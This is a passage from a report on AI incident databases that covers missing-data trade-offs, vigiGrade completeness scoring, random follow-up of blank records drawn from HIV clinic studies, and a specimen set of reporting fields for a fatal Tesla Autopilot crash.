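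These studies involved members of the public, while many AI incident reports come from companies with legal duties and lawyers. But the trade-off is similar. Suppose 10% of incidents are severe, and a long compulsory form deters people from filing 5% of the reports of severe incidents and 20% of the others. The share of severe incidents in the database would rise to 11.7%. Missing reports are also harder to correct for than blank fields.

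Making every field optional is a poor alternative. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. The best compromise is to require an answer for a few important fields and accept a reason code as an answer. Severity should be its own question near the start, and choosing "not yet known" should take about as much effort as giving a rating. A regulator could also call companies about important blanks.

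### Scoring how complete the reports are

Drug-safety agencies measure completeness with vigiGrade, a score that Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, developed for VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. Each report starts at 1 and loses part of its score for missing information:

| Missing information | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Time between taking the drug and the reaction | 50% |
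| Reason for treatment, outcome, patient's sex, patient's age | 30% each |
| Dose, country, reporter's qualification, type of report, free-text comments | 10% each |

If $P_i$ is the penalty for field $i$, or zero when the field is complete, the score is

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-P_i).$$

A report that lacks only the patient's age scores 0.7. One that lacks the dose and the country scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one with nothing filled in scores 0.07. A report that scores at least 0.8 counts as well documented. Approximate information earns partial credit, so giving only an age group lowers the score by 10%, while omitting age lowers it by 30%.

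Even this long-established system receives many incomplete reports. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* states that only 13% of 3.3 million reports from 2007 to 2012 were well documented, and it found that 11.3% of South African reports from 2017 were. Christ and colleagues adapted the score to European data and found averages between 0.41 and 0.59 in four sets of reports.

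A country can use the score to find where its reports are weakest. *vigiGrade Completeness score*, a report prepared for Latvia, gives Latvia's five-year average, a comparison with other countries and results for each field. An AI incident database could give each developer a similar report.

A guess raises a completeness score as much as a fact does, so a high score doesn't mean that the data are accurate or unbiased. A version of the score for AI incidents shouldn't penalise a justified "cannot be known" or "not applicable", because that would reward people for inventing an answer.

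### Following up a random sample of the blanks

The strongest remedy is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of the blank records. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this for postal surveys in 1946, with interviewers visiting a random sample of the people who hadn't replied. Because the sample is random, severe and minor incidents are equally likely to be selected, whatever caused the blanks.

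Suppose a database has 1,000 reports. Of these, 250 give the severity, and 28 of those are severe. Complete-case analysis gives 11.2%, while the worst-case range is 2.8% to 77.8%. The analyst randomly selects 100 of the 750 blanks and gets answers for 90, of which 5 are severe. If the other blanks resemble those 90, the share of all incidents that are severe is

$$\frac{28 + 750 \times \frac{5}{90}}{1000} = 7.0\%.$$

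The follow-up also lets an analyst measure the odds multiplier instead of assuming it. The odds that an incident was severe are 5/85 among the investigated blanks and 28/222 among the completed records, so the multiplier is about 0.47.

Two sources of uncertainty remain. The first is the 10 records for which nobody gave an answer. If none of them was severe, the sample had 5 severe incidents out of 100, and the overall share would be 6.6%. If all 10 were severe, the sample had 15 severe incidents, and the overall share would be 14.1%.

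The second is sampling error, since another random sample would have contained a different number of severe incidents. If the 10 non-answers resemble the 90 answers, a standard 95% interval for the overall share is about 4.6% to 12.1%. Allowing for the possibility that all or none of the 10 were severe widens the interval to about 4.4% to 20.3%. This range still includes the complete-case figure of 11.2% but is far narrower than the original one.

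A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. If the analyst checked 300 blanks and again got answers for 90%, with the same share severe, the 95% interval would narrow to about 5.3–9.5%. But depending on how many of the non-answers were severe, the estimate could still range from 6.6% to 14.1%. Resolving 8 of the original 10 non-answers would narrow this range to 6.6–8.1% if none proved severe. After a modest first sample, following up on non-answers may therefore reduce uncertainty more than checking additional blanks.

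The time needed depends on the number of cases sampled. If each case takes four hours to check, a sample of 100 takes 400 hours, while all 750 would take 3,000. An analyst can also sample some groups more heavily, such as crashes in which an air bag deployed, and use weights to correct for the oversampling.

### What follow-up found in HIV clinics

HIV programmes have used this method because clinics often don't know what happened to patients who stop attending. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, studied 165,464 patients in Zambia, of whom 28,111 were lost to follow-up. They drew a random sample of 2,892 lost patients and sent health workers to find them, requiring at least three attempts.

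The researchers found out whether 2,163 of the patients (75%) were alive, and 17% of those had died. Including these results raised the estimated share of all patients who died within two years of starting treatment from 1.9% to 7.0%. At one clinic, the corrected death rate was 23 times the original.

The share of deaths among the sampled patients would be roughly 13% if none of the remaining quarter, whose outcomes were unknown, had died, and about 38% if all of them had. Such gaps are common. *Mortality of Patients Lost to Follow-Up in Antiretroviral Treatment Programmes* combined studies that tried to trace 6,420 patients and established the outcome for only 63%. Getting 90 answers out of 100, as in the invented example, would be a very good result.

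The cases that remain unresolved after follow-up may be the worst ones. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* describes an attempt to trace all 68 lost patients in a group of 410. The search raised known deaths from 29 to 69. The 22 patients whom nobody could find had started treatment with weaker immune systems than the patients still in care. Analysts should therefore be cautious about assuming that AI incidents that still have missing fields after follow-up resemble the rest of the sample.

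The follow-up method can also affect the results. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* found that lost patients whom workers traced had higher mortality than patients still in care, but those whom researchers found by linking health records had lower mortality. The two methods covered different countries, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap. For AI incidents, an analyst should record whether each follow-up answer came from a company, a hospital, a court or someone else.

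### Who could make companies answer

NHTSA is in a good position to follow up on randomly selected crash reports. It could require companies to investigate them, and it can already penalise incomplete or untruthful answers. The AI Incident Database's editors can only request information, though they could also check court and police records. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, aims to create a path to federal AI incident reporting, but McGregor says it starts with voluntary measures.

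CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Its investigations could establish causes, but if it investigated only significant incidents, the records of minor ones would have more blanks. The agency could reserve some investigators' time for randomly selected reports. Even with legal powers, it couldn't recover deleted logs, and following up blanks wouldn't find incidents that nobody had reported.

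### A specimen set of fields

The table shows how a first notice could describe the fatal Tesla crash in Katy, Texas, based on public accounts. The software would add the report's ID and submission time, and schedule an update for 90 days later.

| Field | Entry | Status | Who judged it, or who could | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity:** worst injury | Death | Known | Database editor | Press report |
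| **Severity:** people killed | 1 | Known | Database editor | Press report |
| **Severity:** property loss, as a range | Blank | Not yet known | Homeowner or insurer | Repair estimate |
| **Cause:** system's role | On, but the driver overrode it with the accelerator | Alleged | The driver, for the first part; a Tesla executive, for the second | Statement to the sheriff's office; social media post |
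| **Cause:** would the death have happened without the system? | Blank | Not yet known | Crash investigators | Event data recorder and onboard logs |
| **Cause:** failed component | Blank | Not yet known | Crash investigators | Onboard logs |
| **Version:** product | Tesla Autopilot | Alleged | Database editor | Press report |
| **Version:** software build | Blank | Not yet known | Tesla or crash investigators | Onboard logs |

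When the form is updated, the entry for the software build could change to a version number, to "withheld" if Tesla or the investigators declined to release it, or to "cannot be known" if the logs hadn't survived. The entry for the failed component would change to "not applicable" if investigators found that nothing had failed. The fourth row could include the OECD monitor's statement that the death was "directly linked" to Autopilot, but the form would show that a language model had made that judgement from news articles.
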